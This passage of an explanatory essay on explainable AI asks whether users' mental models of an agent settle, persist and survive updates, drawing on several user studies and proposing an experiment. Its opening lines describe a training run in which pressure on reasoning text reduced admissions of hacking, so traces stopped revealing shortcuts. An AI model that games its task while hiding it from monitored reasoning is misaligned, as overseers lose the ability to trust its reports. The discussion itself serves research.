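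This run was not part of any production model, so the percentages do not describe what users of Gemini 4 Argon see. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning text caused the change.

A reader usually can't tell from the text whether a model's training included such pressure. An admission in a trace is good evidence that the model took a shortcut, but how strongly a missing admission suggests that it didn't depends on the model's training.

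## Does a user's mental model stay stable over time?

A mental model can be stable in three senses. It can settle after the user has watched the agent make a few moves, it can persist after a break, and it can survive new evidence or a change in the agent. Ehsan and colleagues did not test any of these in their 2019 study.

A stable mental model can also be wrong. A user may quickly come to believe, wrongly, that the frog waits for distant trucks, still believe it a week later and explain away every exception. Stability is therefore useful only when the model is accurate, and even an accurate model should change if the agent changes.

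Norman thought mental models were normally incomplete and unstable. The people he watched forgot details and mixed up similar machines. Those who had used several calculators were often unsure which calculator had which feature, and some doubted things they had understood correctly. Someone who uses several agents might likewise attribute one agent's behavior to another.

### Reasons that let a model settle

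A user's mental model can become stable only if the rationales for similar situations suggest the same rule. Suppose the frog is just left of the middle of the board and steps right, with the rationale "I moved right to get closer to the middle." Later, on a nearly identical board, it makes the same move with the rationale "I moved right to get closer to the edge." Both rationales fit the move, because stepping right takes the frog closer to both the middle and the right-hand edge. But if the frog is already right of the middle, the first rationale implies that it should move left, while the second implies that it should keep moving right.

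Suppose the user starts out undecided between the two rules and assumes each rationale is four times as likely under the rule it suggests as under the other. After the rationale about the middle, the user should be 80% confident that the frog prefers the middle. The rationale about the edge brings this back to 50%. If the two rationales keep alternating, the user's confidence will swing between 80% and 50% however many moves they watch.

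The *Frogger* generators could produce such a pair because they learned from 60 players, who may have favoured different routes. Ehsan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and the five moves in their user studies would have been too few to reveal it.

Rationales have to be consistent and also match the agent's policy, including its exceptions. If a generator always mentioned the middle, the user's model would settle quickly, but perhaps on a rule the agent doesn't follow. If the frog waits for cars driving towards it but not for cars driving away, a rationale that mentions only "a nearby car" will seem to contradict the next move. Designers could look for both problems by using each rationale to predict the agent's moves on other boards, then checking those predictions.

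### How quickly people make up their minds

Even with clear feedback, people may be slow to reach an accurate view of an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each of the 10 trials in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

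Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given their own starting assumptions. The researchers calculated this benchmark by asking people in advance how much one right or wrong answer would change their estimate.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every 10 extra points of confidence people had in the AI at the end of one task, they started the next with 3 to 4 extra points. The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational response, but some carry-over seems reasonable when people know little else about the system.

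The order in which users see events also matters. Nourani, Roy and colleagues studied first impressions of an AI system in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021). According to the summary in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, people who saw the system's strengths early relied on it too much and made significantly more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated it. Two *Frogger* users who watched the same moves in a different order might therefore form different models of the frog.

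Users' habits of phrasing requests can settle within a few sessions. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, recorded in 2023 and 2024. Long-term users kept making new kinds of requests, but within about five sessions they had typically settled on two to four ways of phrasing them. These phrasings differed between users, who did not converge on a best one.

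Wording is only indirect evidence of a mental model, since people may keep a phrase because it works well enough. Other behaviour changes more gradually. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people got better from question to question at deciding when a faulty translation needed replacing. This difference may arise because bad translations had consequences in that task, while a chatbot usually gives a passable answer to a clumsy request.

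### Five days with a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether people's understanding of an agent lasted several days. The agent ran a personal internet radio station, which users could steer by rating songs or describing the music they wanted. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to use it. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar.

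Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would have a particular effect, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles. They used the station as they pleased and answered the same questions again on the fifth day. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first day (p = 0.004) and the fifth (p < 0.001), and neither group's average changed significantly between the two days.

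The group without the extra lesson still became more confident in their understanding, from an average of 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the other group's 5.3. Their mental models had persisted, but they understood the station no better than before.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), people saw a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it. As with the earlier evidence, these ratings do not show whether people got any better at predicting what the chatbot would do.

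The radio study is encouraging, but it did not test the kind of forgetting that Norman described, because people kept using the station. They also answered the same questions twice, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. And although the average scores stayed steady, some people's scores rose while others' fell.

People whose understanding scores improved most were more likely to think adjusting the station was worth the effort, but this accounted for only 7% of the variation in their views. Final scores did not predict satisfaction with the playlists (p = 0.27).

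Kulesza and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the earlier study relied on a researcher teaching in person, with a script, slides and demonstrations, instead of automated explanations. The study therefore shows that people can retain a good explanation of an agent for several days, but not that they would build one from short rationales for individual moves.

### Six weeks outside a manager's office

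The longest study of users' explanations took place in a university's human resources department. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside four managers' offices that showed, with a colour from red to green, whether the manager was free to talk. The system estimated this from signals such as typing, talking and activity on the manager's computer. One group of workers saw only the colour, while another also saw up to three of the signals that most influenced it.

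Over six weeks, the researchers interviewed eight workers five times each, once before the screens went up and four times afterwards. The workers' basic account of how the system reached its estimate hardly changed. One believed throughout that the managers set the colour by hand. When a screen was red although the manager was free, this worker suggested the manager had finished working but "hadn't hit the key".

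This worker was in the group that saw the signals, and took them as justification for the colour the manager had chosen. An explanation can therefore become part of the wrong model it should have corrected. Other workers handled surprises by adding exceptions to their models, such as a "confused" state for a screen that kept changing colour.

Seeing the signals made little difference to people's accounts. Three workers came close to describing the real system, which compared current activity with past patterns, and two of those three had seen only the colour. The researchers suggest that the signals were too low-level to help because the screen did not show how the system combined them. A *Frogger* rationale about one nearby car may have the same limitation.

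Details were less stable than the basic account. When workers learned from the screen that the system used an unfamiliar signal, such as nearby wireless access points, they usually didn't mention it the following week. They also dropped wrong guesses, so a larger share of the signals they listed was correct by the end. But they didn't always have good reasons for ruling a signal out. One worker correctly ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", and another ruled out sound, which the system did use, because a conversation in the manager's office had not changed the screen.

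Eight people are too few to show how common these reactions are. Some may also have repeated their earlier accounts to seem consistent, since the researchers asked for a full description each time.

Users may keep a mistaken belief longer when the system's failures are harder to notice. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 754 conversations for signs of misconceptions. It proposes that some recur because a user who asks for an image can see that the assistant hasn't produced one, while a user who asks it to read a web page may receive an invented answer and ask again later. The data can't show whether this explanation is right, because users who notice a failure may stop using the assistant and so not appear in later conversations.

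### When a better agent breaks an accurate model

An update to an AI can make a user's accurate mental model of it wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

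To test this effect, the researchers built a game in which workers decided whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead spend time to get a perfect answer, but they earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

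After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers' results improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it introduced any, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not been updated.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong accepts its answers on the other 80 and earns $3.20. The updated Marvin makes only 15 mistakes, but suppose they are all on objects the worker trusts. The worker now earns $2.60 from 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones, for a total of $0.20. Learning the new pattern of mistakes would raise the total to $3.40.

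Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

If the old version gets 80 cases right and the new one gets 70 of those right, the compatibility score is 70 / 80, or 0.875. The new version's total accuracy doesn't affect the score. When the researchers retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths on more data, it became more accurate overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. They propose penalizing the new version during retraining for errors the old one did not make. In their tests, developers could often gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy.

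Language models change in similar ways. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on individual requirements fell in 22.9% of cases. Large falls were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't state the requirement. Users are likely to have learned from experience how a model handles these unstated requirements, such as whether its answers are easy to skim.

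Users may adapt faster if they know that something has changed. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 246 chatbot users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, much as new users do. But they knew about the change because they had chosen the new model themselves, which isn't the case with a hidden update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people who don't understand how a system's reasoning has changed may take longer to recover from an update.

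Suppose a developer enlarges the *Frogger* agent's window so that it can detect distant trucks. Users who had correctly learned that the frog ignores those trucks will now be wrong, and users who had been misled into thinking it waits for them may now be right. A useful rationale would be "I waited because I can now detect trucks farther away." The 2019 generators could not have produced it because they had no access to the agent's workings.

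### An experiment to test the 2019 claim

Researchers could test whether detailed rationales give users a stable mental model by randomly assigning people to focused-view rationales, complete-view rationales or none. Everyone would watch the same moves for the same length of time. The Q-learning agent would choose the moves, so there would be a known policy to predict.

1. **First session:** Participants watch 40 moves. After every 10, they predict the agent's next move on 10 new boards, without rationales or feedback. These tests show whether their predictions settle, and how accurate they are.
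2. **One week later:** Participants return without having seen the agent in between. They make predictions on different boards that match the earlier ones in everything that affects the agent's choice, so they can't rely on remembered answers.
3. **Changed agent:** Half of each group then watches an agent with a larger window, while the other half continues with the original. Both halves watch 20 more moves with the same style of rationale as before and take another test.

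Some test boards should include a distant truck or another feature that makes the agent act differently from a sensible human player. The researchers would score consistency and accuracy separately. Someone who makes the same prediction on 90% of matching boards but is right on only 40% has a stable model that is mostly wrong. In the final stage, only people with the changed agent should revise their predictions.

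If the complete-view rationales fail, the cause could be either their detail or any false reasons they give. A fourth group that reads equally detailed rationales based on the agent's window and scores would help show which. If this group predicted well and the complete-view group did not, the false reasons would be the more likely cause.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of the studies of explanations so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, it would need

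*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98 people per group

If accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this would be a 6-point difference. If one person in five failed to return, each group would need to start with about 123 people. The changed-agent stage splits the groups in half, so it would need twice as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

A week is long enough to test memory but probably too short to show the effects of months of use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for four weeks because earlier research suggested that non-linear patterns take at least that long to emerge. A longer version of the *Frogger* experiment could also show whether people keep reading detailed rationales after the novelty wears off.
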